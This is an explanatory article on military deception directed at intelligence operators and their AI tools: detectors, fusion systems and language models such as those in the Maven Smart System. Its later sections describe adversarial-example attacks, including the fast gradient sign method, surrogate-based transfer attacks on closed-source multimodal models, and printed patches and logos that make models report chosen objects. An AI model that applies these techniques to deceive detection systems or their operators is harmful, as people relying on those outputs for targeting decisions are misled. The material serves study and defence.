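# Military deception aimed at operators and their AI tools

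## Military deception and the AI tools used in intelligence and targeting

On 12 February 1942 the German warships Scharnhorst, Gneisenau and Prinz Eugen broke out of the port of Brest while German transmitters jammed the British radar sites. The Germans had jammed the same sites at the same time every day, so the British operators were used to the interference and attributed it to the atmosphere. *Army Support to Military Deception* (2019), a U.S. Army field manual, cites the case as an example of conditioning.

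Armed forces and intelligence services use AI tools (machine-learning software that detects, classifies, summarises or recommends) to help an operator, the person who judges or decides on the basis of the output. Military deception aimed at operators and their AI tools is a planned attempt to mislead one or both, so that an adversary's decision-maker acts, or fails to act, to the deceiver's advantage. Often the deceiver wants the tool's output to differ from the operator's own reading of the same scene. For instance, the car tyres that Russian crews laid on parked bombers hide very little from a person but may disrupt software that matches shapes. In other cases the deceiver wants the operator's judgement and the tool's output to be wrong in the same way, or wants the operator to stop using a tool that works.

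### The decision-maker and the routes to them

In American doctrine, the target of military deception is a person. The 2017 revision of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-13.4*, the reference text for all the US services, defines military deception as deliberately misleading an adversary's decision-makers so that they act, or fail to act, in a way that helps the friendly mission. Getting them to believe something false is not enough. Planners use a sequence they call "see, think, do" to ask whether the target sees the staged event, whether the target accepts the observation as valid, and what the target will do about it.

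Deception planners start with the action they want from the enemy, such as keeping its armoured reserve out of reach of the main attack for the first 36 hours. They then work out what the enemy commander would have to believe to take that action, and what someone on the enemy's side would have to observe for the commander to believe it.

Observations reach the commander through what planners call conduits. A conduit consists of a sensor that registers a signature, a means of transmission, intermediate nodes that may process the information, and delivery to the commander. A node that aggregates, condenses or slants information is a filter. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call a conduit simple if data reach the decision-maker without passing through a filter, and complex if filters may change the content, add context or change when the data arrive.

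A deceiver has to know these routes in some detail. A signal has no effect if no working conduit picks it up or if it arrives after the decision, so planners estimate how long each filter takes. They also look for competing observables, meaning anything in view that contradicts the story. Deception gets harder as the target gains channels for checking the truth, but each additional channel the deceiver manipulates makes the target more likely to believe the story. The U.S. Army calls this Jones' dilemma, after the British scientific-intelligence expert R. V. Jones.

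Both publications treat the enemy's collection system as the main conduit for a deception, and normally not as its target. Under this scheme, an AI tool that sorts drone video would be a filter in a complex conduit. Fooling it would be useful only to the extent that the result changed what a commander did.

More recent texts keep this scheme but extend it to machines as well as people. In June 2024 the Marine Corps replaced a twelve-year-old manual with a new publication, *Deception*. According to *After a Decade, the Marine Corps Releases New Deception Doctrine* (2024), it uses the same questions about what the enemy should see, think and do. *The Future of Deception in War* (Ryan and Singer, 2025) notes that an earlier Marine Corps publication, *Information* (2022), gives the aim as deceiving "the human mind, the machine the human relies on, or both". *Train to Lie* (2026), by US Army officer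 Turner Shaw in Small Wars Journal, still treats the Army's 2019 manual as current doctrine but faults it for offering nothing below brigade level.

Public doctrine only partly covers the deception of AI tools. Before its 2019 manual, the Army relied on deception doctrine from the Joint Chiefs and the Department of Defense, partly because the tactics are traditionally classified, as Marcec (2019) explained in *Combined Arms Center releases new Army-specific military deception doctrine*. The Joint Chiefs put their section on cyberspace and deception in a classified appendix.

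### Hiding, showing and the use of doubt

Barton Whaley, a leading American scholar of deception, divided it into hiding the real and showing the false. NATO has a very similar principle. Hiding and showing usually go together. Before the second battle of El Alamein in 1942, British troops hid tanks under covers that made them look like supply trucks. They also built a dummy water pipeline to suggest a slow build-up in the south. Charlie Phelps recounts the operation in the Modern War Institute's *Deceive or Die*.

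Donald Daniel and Katherine Herbig sorted deceptions by their effect on the target's mind. A-type deception raises ambiguity by giving the target several plausible accounts, so that it delays or spreads its forces thin. M-type, or misleading, deception lowers ambiguity by making one wrong account attractive, until the target is, in the Joint Chiefs' phrase, "very certain and very wrong". The Allies used both to cover the Normandy landings. They threatened invasions through Norway and the Balkans, which gave the Germans more possibilities to consider, and encouraged them to think that any landing in France would come at the Pas-de-Calais.

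Whether a deceiver should increase ambiguity or mislead depends on the target. The U.S. Army recommends increasing ambiguity against commanders who are indecisive or risk-averse. Misleading works better against strong-minded commanders, but it requires much fuller knowledge of the enemy's processes and intelligence systems. A deceiver also benefits from knowing what the target already believes, since reinforcing a belief is easier than changing it. Hitler and his senior advisers expected an invasion at the Pas-de-Calais before the Allies did anything to persuade them.

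Both types of deception also apply to an operator working with an AI tool. The same altered object can work as A-type or M-type deception, depending on whether the operator habitually checks the tool's label against the image. An operator who notices that the two conflict loses time resolving the doubt, while one who accepts the label without looking ends up confidently wrong.

### Detectors, fusion systems and language models

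The IAPS policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems* defines these systems as tools that process large volumes of data and generate recommendations for military decision-makers. The oldest kind in wide use is the detector, a computer-vision model that finds and labels objects in satellite images or drone video. Fusion systems combine reports from radar, imagery, intercepted communications and other sources, and estimate which reports concern the same object. Language models summarise documents, answer questions in ordinary language and draft options.

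These tools all learn from examples rather than from a written description of, say, a missile launcher. Engineers give a model many examples, which people have usually labelled if the model is a detector, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs closely match the examples. The model then applies those numbers to new material. The Forge, an Australian defence website, describes the result as a large set of statistical predictions that rest solely on probabilities from the training data. A model can therefore do very well on scenes like those in its training data and badly on others. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) names faulty training data and a mismatch between training data and the real world as sources of error in military systems.

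*Negative, suppression is VOID* (Strom, 2021), a Marine Corps officer's thesis, uses a simple model to show how deception can mislead AI tools. Strom generated clusters of simulated points and trained software to draw a boundary between them. A deceiver can shift a point to the wrong side of the boundary, or tamper with the training points so that the software draws the boundary in the wrong place.

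A detector gives each object it finds a label and a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. Someone sets a threshold, and the tool flags whatever scores above it. A score of 0.9 means the label is right nine times in ten only if developers have checked the scores against known outcomes, on images like the ones now coming in.

The tool can miss a real object, which is a false negative, or raise a flag where there is no real object, which is a false positive. Suppose an area yields 10,000 image tiles, ten of which contain a launcher. A detector that finds 90 per cent of launchers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the empty tiles will raise about 109 flags, of which nine are real. The operator has to reject about eleven flags in every twelve, and the detector still misses one launcher. If the operator's unit raises the threshold so that the detector flags only one empty tile in a thousand,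 it might find seven launchers among 17 flags and miss three. These figures are illustrative, but with an imperfect detector some trade-off between missed objects and false flags is unavoidable.

Whaley's division of deception into hiding and showing matches these errors. Hiding pushes a real object's score below the threshold, and showing lifts a false object's score above it. Where real targets are rare and most flags are already false, one more false alarm gives an operator little reason to suspect deception.

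Language models' errors are less visible. The models predict sequences of words from statistical probability, and Chatham House observes that they will likely be right most of the time but not always. An invented detail reads as smoothly as a true one, and an operator can discover an omission only by checking the original reports, which takes the time the summary was supposed to save.

### The Maven Smart System

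The best documented tool of this kind is the Maven Smart System, the US Department of Defense's main software platform for intelligence and targeting. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 and first used to run computer vision on drone video, because cameras were recording far more than analysts could watch. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, a data-integration company, replaced it. The fullest public description, *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* by the Washington think tank CSIS, relies partly on unpublished Palantir documents and official demonstrations.

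Computer-vision models find possible targets in live satellite or drone feeds, and a yellow box appears around each one on the user's screen. The models also assign confidence scores to the detections, according to Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare*. Human analysts still have to review and validate the labels. The platform puts the detections on a map together with other intelligence. The version at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. From the same screen, a user can select a detected target, compare the available strike assets by time, distance and fuel, order the strike and watch the result.

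Language models, added later, let users query the data in plain language and analyse documents they upload. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said the models can also take in thousands of detections and find patterns across time. Anthropic's model Claude powered these functions until the company and the Pentagon fell out in 2026 over which uses the contract should permit. In doctrinal terms, this arrangement puts several filters in series, so a mistaken yellow box can reappear as a line in a summary, where nothing about it looks doubtful.

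Militaries value these tools for their speed. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven and about twenty staff to match the performance of a celebrated Iraq war targeting cell that had more than two thousand. CSIS cites this as a measure of productivity, but it also means that far fewer people are there to notice something odd.

The Maven Smart System was in heavy use by 2026. The United States struck more than 1,000 targets with its help in the first 24 hours of the war against Iran, which began on 28 February. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. In September a Pentagon official said Maven had more than 100,000 users (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Pentagon's AI chief said it had by then replaced "six, eight,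 ten" older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*).

Much less is public about how people use Maven under pressure. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot, but Chatham House found it unclear how, and to what extent, US forces were using Maven in Iran. Neither Chatham House nor CSIS gives a rate of false negatives or false positives, or says how often users overrule the tool. Outside scrutiny may also be getting harder. The office that oversees Maven was renamed the Super Intelligence Office in 2026, and *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) quotes experts as saying that it should share more with the public, as its predecessor had.

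Intelligence used for targeting can be wrong without any enemy deception. On the first day of the war, a strike hit a girls' school in Minab and killed at least 168 people by Iran's count. Klare describes a preliminary Central Command assessment that US intelligence maps did not show the site's conversion from military to civilian use. It is unclear whether AI played any part, and officials told the New York Times that human error was the more likely cause. False information planted by an enemy could cause the same kind of error if it entered a database and nobody corrected it in time.

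### Maurin's argument: the whole chain as target

Because so much software now sits between sensor and commander, some writers no longer see the enemy commander as the only target of deception. In *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, Maurin (2026) argues that deception is also aimed at the entire automated chain of sensing, classification and decision, including the tempo at which that chain produces decisions. On this view, a decoy (a false object or signal meant to pass for a real one) may be useful even if the classifier rejects it, as long as it first uses up analysts' attention or the classifier's capacity. Maurin judges a deception by whether the enemy spends more on engaging the decoy than the deceiver spends on it, and by whether it gives the deceiver freedom of action.

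Maurin's own evidence comes from deceiving people. On the night of 5 January 2025, in a command post at Pokrovsk in Ukraine, he pretended over the radio to be in a trench at Kotlyne and called for help, knowing that Russian forces were listening. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers and an unarmed third person coming out of a bunker to check the trench, so the Ukrainians learned who held it. Maurin acknowledges that the effect on automated classifiers is "my proposal, not an observed result" and that not every targeting chain is automated. He founded Fog Defence, a company that develops decoys, so he also has a commercial interest.

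*Military Deception* (Geist and Blumenthal, 2019) pointed out that fusing data from many sensors about many targets requires approximations that will sometimes give wrong answers, and that a deceiver might learn to exploit them. The hiding side would have an advantage because it can model its own forces from good data, while the searching side must build its algorithms on noisy and possibly false data. Ryan and Singer also expect deceivers to target the algorithms that support human decisions. *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025) describes Chinese military writing on "counter-AI warfare" that has the same aim. These are forecasts and intentions, and none of them shows a fielded system being fooled.

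An exercise in Alaska comes closer to showing a chain fail, though people carried out the key steps. Shaw's troop left radios broadcasting in empty country beside heated tents, with false snowmobile trails around them. The opposing side's electronic-warfare equipment picked up the signal and cued a drone, whose operator saw the heat and tracks and took them as confirmation. The opponents then occasionally sent attack drones against an empty tent. The drone operator's check added nothing because Shaw's troop had staged the heat and tracks too. Shaw gives no count of how often the deception worked.

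How far Maurin departs from the older doctrine depends on where people are in the chain from detection to strike. If an operator validates the classifier's output, as in the public accounts of Maven, the classifier is still a filter, and the deceiver still has to get the falsehood past the operator and into a commander's decision. Phelps takes roughly this position, arguing that human cognition directs warfare even with growing machine assistance. But the room for that cognition may be shrinking. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, reports on software agents that would leave a commander very little time to ask where an option came from. Where software goes from detection to strike without human involvement, the classifier effectively makes the decision. The Joint Chiefs' definition of deception, which is written around human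 decision-makers, does not cover that case.

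## How operators and AI tools divide the work, and where their pictures can part

An operator who checks a detector's output sees very little of the material the detector processed. Several steps lie between the sensor and the operator's screen, and each can lose information.

### From collection to decision

The work begins with collection. Satellites, drones and other sensors record a place because someone chose to point them there, and people tend to keep watching the same places, so a launcher parked somewhere else may never enter the workflow. Analysts at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) may spend up to half their time on familiar activity in places that everybody is already watching, according to Lopez in *Artificial Intelligence Can Free Imagery Analysts to Focus More on the Unknown*.

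Software then screens what the sensors record, which is harder than most everyday computer vision. A speaker on The Cipher Brief, a national-security website, compared it with an airport passport gate, where the traveller's face fills about 80 per cent of the camera's view. Intelligence agencies look for objects that fill a tiny part of the image and that someone is trying to hide.

Analysts use the detector's flags for triage, as NGA's director told Congress in Bredenkamp (2026), *LTG Bredenkamp Witness Statement*. But there are far too many flags for people to look at them all. Bredenkamp's predecessor spoke of "millions of detects" a day in Whitworth (2025), *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*. At ten seconds each, a single million would occupy about 350 people for an eight-hour shift. Whitworth said the agency was using AI to help sift the detections, so software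 helps choose which flags anyone looks at.

An analyst compares the flag with the image and any other sources, then confirms or rejects it. Some decision-support systems would do more than flag images for review. In a hypothetical case from IAPS, analysts start from a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of harm to nearby civilians. A commander, advised by a military lawyer, then decides whether to strike.

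Fixed sites such as bases often go through a different process, in which people review the targets first. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes this process from interviews with former military leaders. US Central Command keeps a list of such targets, compiled over decades, which military lawyers scrutinise. Reviewers check the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice an anomaly, they can ask for computer vision to compare satellite images pixel by pixel, but otherwise the software may never make the comparison.

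### How much a person sees

Direct figures for the share of material that people examine are scarce, and the clearest one dates from 2017, the year Project Maven began. In an opinion piece republished by the blog Strategic Study India (2017), an unnamed US defence official said that 99 per cent of all drone video had not been reviewed by anyone. Given its age and anonymous source, the figure is a poor guide to current practice.

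Computer vision has since helped analysts sort through 40 per cent more sensor imagery in a year, according to Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA’s Whitworth Says*, though a person did not necessarily look closely at 40 per cent more images. Bredenkamp expects the volume of data reaching NGA to more than triple by fiscal year 2032, which implies growth of roughly 20 per cent a year. Unless the agency adds analysts at the same rate or they work faster, the share of it that a person sees will fall.

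The shift to AI may already have gone further with sound and text. According to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, AI replaces 99 per cent of the human labour in extracting intelligence from them. That figure doesn't measure how much material people never see or hear, but people doing a hundredth of the former work can hardly be listening to most of the recordings.

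People also get less time for each item. Whitworth said Army leaders wanted units to make a thousand decisions an hour about targets, including decisions to dismiss a target. That is one decision every 3.6 seconds, or 72 seconds per decision for each person if twenty people divided the work evenly.

These limits matter more because detectors often make mistakes. According to Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects with about 60 per cent accuracy, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. Newer models may do better, and a single accuracy figure does not separate missed objects from false alarms. Analysts' higher accuracy helps only with the images that reach them.

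### Four possible outcomes

When a deceiver stages a scene, four outcomes are possible. In the first, the tool's output and the operator's reading are both correct, and the deception fails, though it may have delayed the operator.

A deception can also fool only the tool, producing a split picture in which the tool's output differs from the operator's own reading of the scene. If the tool flags a decoy, the operator looks at it and rejects the flag. But if the tool misses a real launcher, the operator never sees it, even though they would have recognised it at once.

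Sometimes only the operator is fooled. Suppose a tank has a cover that makes it look like a supply truck, as some British tanks did before El Alamein. A detector working on thermal images correctly flags the tank, but the operator checks an ordinary photograph, sees a truck and rejects the flag, so the human check makes the result worse.

A deception can also fool both the operator and the software. A decoy with the right shape and heat may do this, and so may a false database entry that both rely on. There is then no disagreement to prompt a second look. A commander may even take the operator's agreement as independent confirmation, although both readings rest on the same false evidence.

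### The chance that a deception survives

For workflows in which the tool screens first, a simple formula gives the chance that a deception gets through:

P(deception survives) = P(tool fooled) × P(operator fails to catch it | tool fooled)

The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose a disguise fools the tool one time in five, and also fools one in five operators who look at the raw image. If the disguise is meant to hide an object, then when the tool is fooled, it doesn't flag the image and no operator looks at it. The second term is then close to 1, and the disguise succeeds nearly 20 per cent of the time, rather than the 4 per cent found by multiplying the two rates. The term stays a little below 1 because another sensor or an informant may report the object, or someone may audit a sample of the unflagged images.

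When the tool mistakes a decoy for a real object, it shows the decoy to the operator, so the second term depends on the operator's skill, the time available and how the screen presents the flag. A deceiver therefore has to fool both the tool and the operator to get a decoy struck, but usually only the tool to hide something.

An operator who sees the tool's answer first is also doing a different task from one who starts with only the image. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, argue that the way a system presents a recommendation can predispose people to accept it. They worry more about systems that nominate targets, such as Israel's Lavender, which ranks people by the threat they supposedly pose, than about systems that only process intelligence. Both kinds can make the same mistake, but a mistaken nomination can lead more directly to a killing. IAPS adds that operators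 are more likely to accept an output that fits what they already expected.

Showing operators the tool's answer first does not always help the deceiver. A flag can draw the operator's eye to a detail they would have overlooked, and an operator tired of false alarms may reject the next flag whether it is true or not. Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence, measure the effect that helps the deceiver. Testers can estimate the second term only by watching people use the tool, not by measuring how well they read images on their own.

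Lowering one of the two terms can also raise the other. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, cites an argument by the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues that AI can often be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people pay less attention to a system that seldom fails. Suppose an upgrade halves the chance that a decoy fools the tool, from 20 to 10 per cent, but operators relax and miss 70 per cent of the tool's errors instead of 30 per cent. The decoy's chance of surviving rises from 6 to 7 per cent. These numbers are invented, and real operators might relax much less.

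The formula leaves out the case where the tool is right and the operator is wrong. Including it means adding a second product, P(tool right) × P(operator overrules it | tool right). Requiring human review lowers the first product but can raise the second, particularly if the deceiver designed the disguise to fool people.

### An illustration with launchers

The figures below are invented for illustration. Images of an area are divided into 10,000 tiles, 50 of which contain a launcher. The tool finds 90 per cent of the launchers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the empty tiles. One operator can review 150 tiles and recognises any launcher in them. The enemy then tries either concealment, which cuts the tool's detection rate to 30 per cent, or decoys, which add 500 flagged tiles.

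| | No deception | Concealment | Decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launchers the tool flags | 45 | 15 | 45 |
| Tiles flagged in all | about 145 | about 115 | about 645 |
| Tiles the operator reviews | all | all | 150 |
| Launchers the operator finds | 45 | 15 | about 10 |

When launchers are concealed, the operator sees nothing wrong. They clear the whole queue with time to spare and make no mistakes, but the result is missing 35 launchers. Someone who knew the usual number of flags might notice about thirty fewer, but before concluding that launchers were hidden, they would have to rule out cloud and the possibility that the launchers had moved away that day.

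The decoys do slightly more damage, but the operator can see that something is happening. About 116 of the 150 tiles reviewed show decoys, and nearly 500 flagged tiles remain unopened. The operator recognises every decoy they see, so the survival formula counts each reviewed decoy as a failure. But the decoys have still kept about 35 launchers out of the operator's sight by using up attention. The formula misses this effect because it measures only whether a falsehood is believed.

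This result assumes the operator opens the tiles in random order. If the tool ranks them by confidence score and the decoys score higher than the real launchers, the first 150 tiles are all decoys and the operator finds nothing. If the launchers score highest, the operator finds all 45 and the decoys have very little effect.

### The Minab school strike

Bad data may have passed review without any deception before the strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab on 28 February 2026. Missiles hit the compound three times. Just Security describes video and fragments consistent with Tomahawk cruise missiles, which only the United States is known to operate in this war. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 deaths, including scores of elementary-school-age children.

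Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026) adds details from the New York Times's reporting on the US military's preliminary findings. The outdated information came from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The school was designated a target because the agency's data still showed it as part of the Iranian base next door. According to the newspaper's own analysis, a fence had separated the school from the base since some time between 2013 and 2016.

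The correct information existed. Albergotti reports that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and that a business listing included the school. Reviewers who did not compare current images with older ones would have had little reason to doubt the target, and it is unclear whether anyone asked for the software comparison. According to The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, an analyst had noted changes at the site years earlier, but others missed the note, and the systems involved did not exchange data. SpaceWatch.Global's *GEOINT 2026* (2026) reports a similar point from Major General Paul Lynch, a NATO intelligence official, who said recent failures in intelligence support to Ukraine were "almost never collection failures" but failures of integration.

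Reviewers may also have been overloaded. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* cites a Washington Post report that the military added hundreds of locations to its potential target lists in the weeks before the attack, though it is unclear whether the school was among them.

Accounts differ on AI's role. Albergotti's sources blame people, and Albergotti thinks AI would have been unlikely to make the error. Klare calls the role of AI unclear but says Central Command's preliminary assessment found that the school had ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* notes that targeting platforms can flag old data and prompt further checks. The institute argues that if the system did receive outdated data, the failure was preventable.

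The full investigation might settle this, but in July the military had still not ordered the standard review of the intelligence behind the strike, according to CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026). In October the Pentagon planned to withhold its report until after the November midterm elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026). If the preliminary account holds, the reviewers checked the target against the same outdated record that put it on the list, so their check could not have caught the mistake.

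### Pfaff's account of distributed judgement

It is hard to describe Minab as a mistake by one operator or one tool. Pfaff, who directs a research department at the US Army War College, offers a way to think about such failures. Pfaff argues that cognition in a combat unit is spread across people, models, data, networks and processes, and that AI changes how it is spread. Machines do more of the sorting, anomaly detection and drafting of explanations, while people interpret the picture, weigh risks and decide. A commander should therefore ask whether the whole arrangement fits its environment, since it can be a poor fit even if the model tests well.

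Pfaff divides this fit into three parts. Representational fit concerns whether the system detects the relevant facts and presents them intelligibly. In the launcher example, concealment damages it directly. Inferential fit concerns whether people and machines together produce plausible explanations suited to the context. It fails when an analyst reads a drop in flags as an enemy withdrawal but the launchers are under nets. Adaptive fit concerns whether the explanations lead to timely decisions, and whether feedback corrects the system's picture over repeated cycles.

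The commentary is a conceptual argument without measurements, and it addresses uncertainty in general, not deception in particular. Pfaff concedes that reliability is an adequate standard for tools that identify enemy vehicles, because operators can in principle verify an identification and have a faulty model retrained. This works for what the tool flags, but deception can hide launchers from it, and nobody verifies a tile that the tool passed over. If engineers retrain the model only on detections that operators have confirmed, the new training data will also lack the concealed launchers.

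## Images that a model misreads and a person does not

An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered so that a model misreads it. The alteration affects mainly the model, and a person looking at the same image still recognises a launcher, whereas a camouflage net hides the launcher from both. Where software screens images first, adversarial examples work better for hiding real objects than for making the model report false ones, because an operator who opens a falsely flagged image can reject the flag. An operator who reads only a model's written summary does not see the image and so cannot make this check.

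### How small changes add up

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples". They searched for the smallest change that would make a classifier give a wrong label, and found one for every image they tried. The classifier labelled every picture in one altered set "ostrich", although the pictures looked the same as the originals. Random noise is far less effective. A classifier still labelled 51 per cent of handwritten digits correctly when noise made them hardly readable, but it labelled none correctly after computed changes about a sixteenth as strong.

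A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, published a much quicker way to compute such a change, the fast gradient sign method:

x' = x + ε·sign(∇L)

Here x is the original image, written as a list of pixel values, and x' is the altered image. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets further from the correct label. For each pixel, the gradient ∇L gives how fast the loss would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. The sign function keeps only whether that rate is positive or negative, and ε is the amount by which each pixel changes. Engineers train a model by using gradients to adjust its internal numbers so that the loss falls, but the attacker uses them to adjust only the image, so that the loss rises.

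A toy example shows how small changes to many pixels can mislead a classifier. Suppose a grey image has 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results and reports a launcher if the total is above zero. An image of a real launcher scores +0.5. The attacker darkens every pixel that has a positive weight by 0.01 and brightens every pixel that has a negative weight by the same amount, which is about two and a half steps on the usual 255-step brightness scale. Each change lowers the score by only 0.0001, but 10,000 of them lower it by 1, to −0.5, so the classifier no longer reports a launcher.

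In general the score shifts by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of pixels. If the attacker chose the direction of each pixel's 0.01 change at random, most of the effects would cancel, and the score would typically move by about 0.01 instead of 1.

Goodfellow and colleagues altered images of handwritten digits by changing each pixel by up to a quarter of the brightness range, which left the digits easy for people to read. One neural network misread 89.4 per cent of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent. A high confidence score therefore does not show that an image is unaltered.

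One explanation for neural networks' vulnerability is that they behave much like the linear classifier in the example. Later measurements don't fit this well. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its altered version usually fall in regions where the network follows different linear rules. These rules also changed more often along the direction of the attack than along a random one. The linear example still shows how tiny changes accumulate, but it doesn't fully explain how a deep network behaves.

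*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) reviews another explanation, from Ilyas and colleagues. On this view, models learn patterns that help predict the right label but that a small change can disrupt. Networks trained only on adversarial images still did well on new natural images, so the patterns carried real information. When the researchers removed the fragile patterns from the training data, the networks became harder to fool but less accurate. If this explanation is right, developers may have to give up some accuracy on ordinary images to get a detector that resists attack.

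### Transfer to models the attacker cannot inspect

The formula needs the model's gradient, which an attacker has only in a white-box attack, where the model's internals are known. An enemy will rarely have a copy of a fielded detector. Without one, an attacker can compute the change on a substitute model, called a surrogate, and hope it also works on the real one. RAND has tested how much knowledge of the detector helps an attacker.

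Szegedy and colleagues found that image changes computed to fool one network sometimes fool another. Changes computed on one small network caused errors on 20.3 per cent of images in another with fewer units, while stronger random noise caused none. Changes computed on the second network caused errors on only 6.6 per cent of images in the first. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) cite a finding by Liu and colleagues that changes transfer much better when the attacker designs them to fool several surrogate models at once.

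Many current attacks also aim for a particular wrong answer. The attacker picks a target image, say of a car park, and adjusts the source image in hundreds of small steps until the surrogates represent the two images almost identically. The surrogates are usually public image encoders such as CLIP, which turn a picture into a list of numbers. Many vision-language models, which take in images and answer in text, are built on such encoders. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, suggest that the models may inherit the encoders' weaknesses.

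### Patches and changes spread over every pixel

An adversarial patch concentrates the change in one place. In the toy example, altering only 200 of the 10,000 pixels would produce the same shift of 1 if each changed by 0.5 instead of 0.01. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) describes an attack of this type that altered 2 per cent of an image's pixels, near the border, and made a classifier label a daisy as a jaguar.

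For a military deceiver, the main difference is that a change spread over the whole image generally requires access to the image file, while a patch does not. Nobody on the ground controls every pixel that a satellite records. A deceiver might get access by breaking into a network, or more easily by posting altered pictures online for the other side to collect. Elsayed and colleagues note that some spread-out changes still work after someone photographs them, but Zhou and Firestone point out that a small rotation or rescaling usually restores the correct label. Field trials have concentrated on patches because a deceiver can print or paint one and put it on a vehicle, although people can see it.

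### What people perceive

Researchers long assumed that people were immune to these changes. Elsayed and colleagues tested this with 38 people, who saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds and then chose between two labels, such as cat and dog. The team computed the changes on ten models, with an added layer that imitated the blurring of the human eye. They used an ε of 32 brightness steps out of 255, which people could notice. As a control, they flipped the pattern of changes upside down before adding it to the picture, which kept the amount of noise the same but removed nearly all its effect on models.

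Of the 35 people who sorted cats from dogs, 29 were less accurate on the attacked pictures than on clean ones, and 22 were less accurate on them than on the control pictures. In another part of the experiment, neither label was correct, and people chose the one the attack favoured more often than chance, which makes it unlikely that the noise had simply spoiled the picture.

Elsayed and colleagues judged that the changes would not generally fool someone with unlimited time. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, later gave 50 people the cat-and-dog task without a time limit. The participants got 13.5 per cent of the attacked pictures wrong, against 8.9 per cent of the controls. The difference may be because such large changes cover up useful detail. Army leaders want each targeting decision to take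 3.6 seconds, which is still more than fifty times as long as the pictures were on screen in the 2018 experiment.

Zhou and Firestone tested whether people who know that a machine has misread an image can guess the label it gave. They ran eight experiments with 1,800 people. In the first, people looked at abstract patterns that a classifier had labelled as familiar objects, and chose between the classifier's label and a random one. They picked the classifier's label 74 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance. People also did better than chance when the misreading was caused by a small patch near the border of a photograph. But Zhou and Firestone doubted that anyone could do this when it was caused by tiny changes spread over every pixel.

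Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed Zhou and Firestone's data and found much weaker agreement between people and the classifier than the original paper had suggested. Zhou and Firestone had often reported the share of people who beat chance, even if only barely. Given 48 labels to choose from, people matched the classifier on only about 10 per cent of images, against 2 per cent by chance. Dujmović and colleagues then ran a test in which the wrong labels were also plausible. For a glowing orange curve that the classifier called a volcano, for example, the other choices were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. Agreement was only 28.5 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. An operator who suspects a patch may therefore be able to guess its purpose from a short list of unlike objects, but probably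 not from a list of similar vehicles.

The best evidence on small changes comes from Veerabadran and colleagues. In each of their three main experiments, about 390 people saw two nearly identical versions of a picture, with no time limit, and chose the one that looked more like a given object. In one experiment, the researchers altered one version to push a model towards one wrong label, such as "cat", and the other towards a different wrong label, such as "truck". They asked people which looked more like a cat. The changes ranged from 2 to 16 brightness steps.

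Even at 2 steps, people's choices followed the attack on 52 per cent of trials. A neural network that the researchers had not used to compute the changes followed it on 85.3 per cent. The effect on people grew with the size of the change. But even at 16 steps, people made few mistakes when they only had to name the object in a single picture.

Changes of this size can therefore influence people when they are forced to choose between two near-copies, but an operator looking at one image would very probably still name the object correctly. None of these experiments involved imagery analysts or overhead images, so the effect on a trained analyst looking for a small, blurred object could be larger or smaller.

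The claim also does not distinguish a change that nobody notices from one that people notice but consider harmless. The noise in the 2018 experiment was visible, but a viewer could easily have blamed it on a poor camera. *Wearable Logo, Silent Hijack* (2026) tested a visible logo on clothing against models that read visible-light and infrared images. When asked to describe the scene, the models reported an object the attacker had chosen in about 30 per cent of visible-light images and 41 per cent of infrared ones. The test counted only answers that treated the object as really present rather than printed on the clothes.

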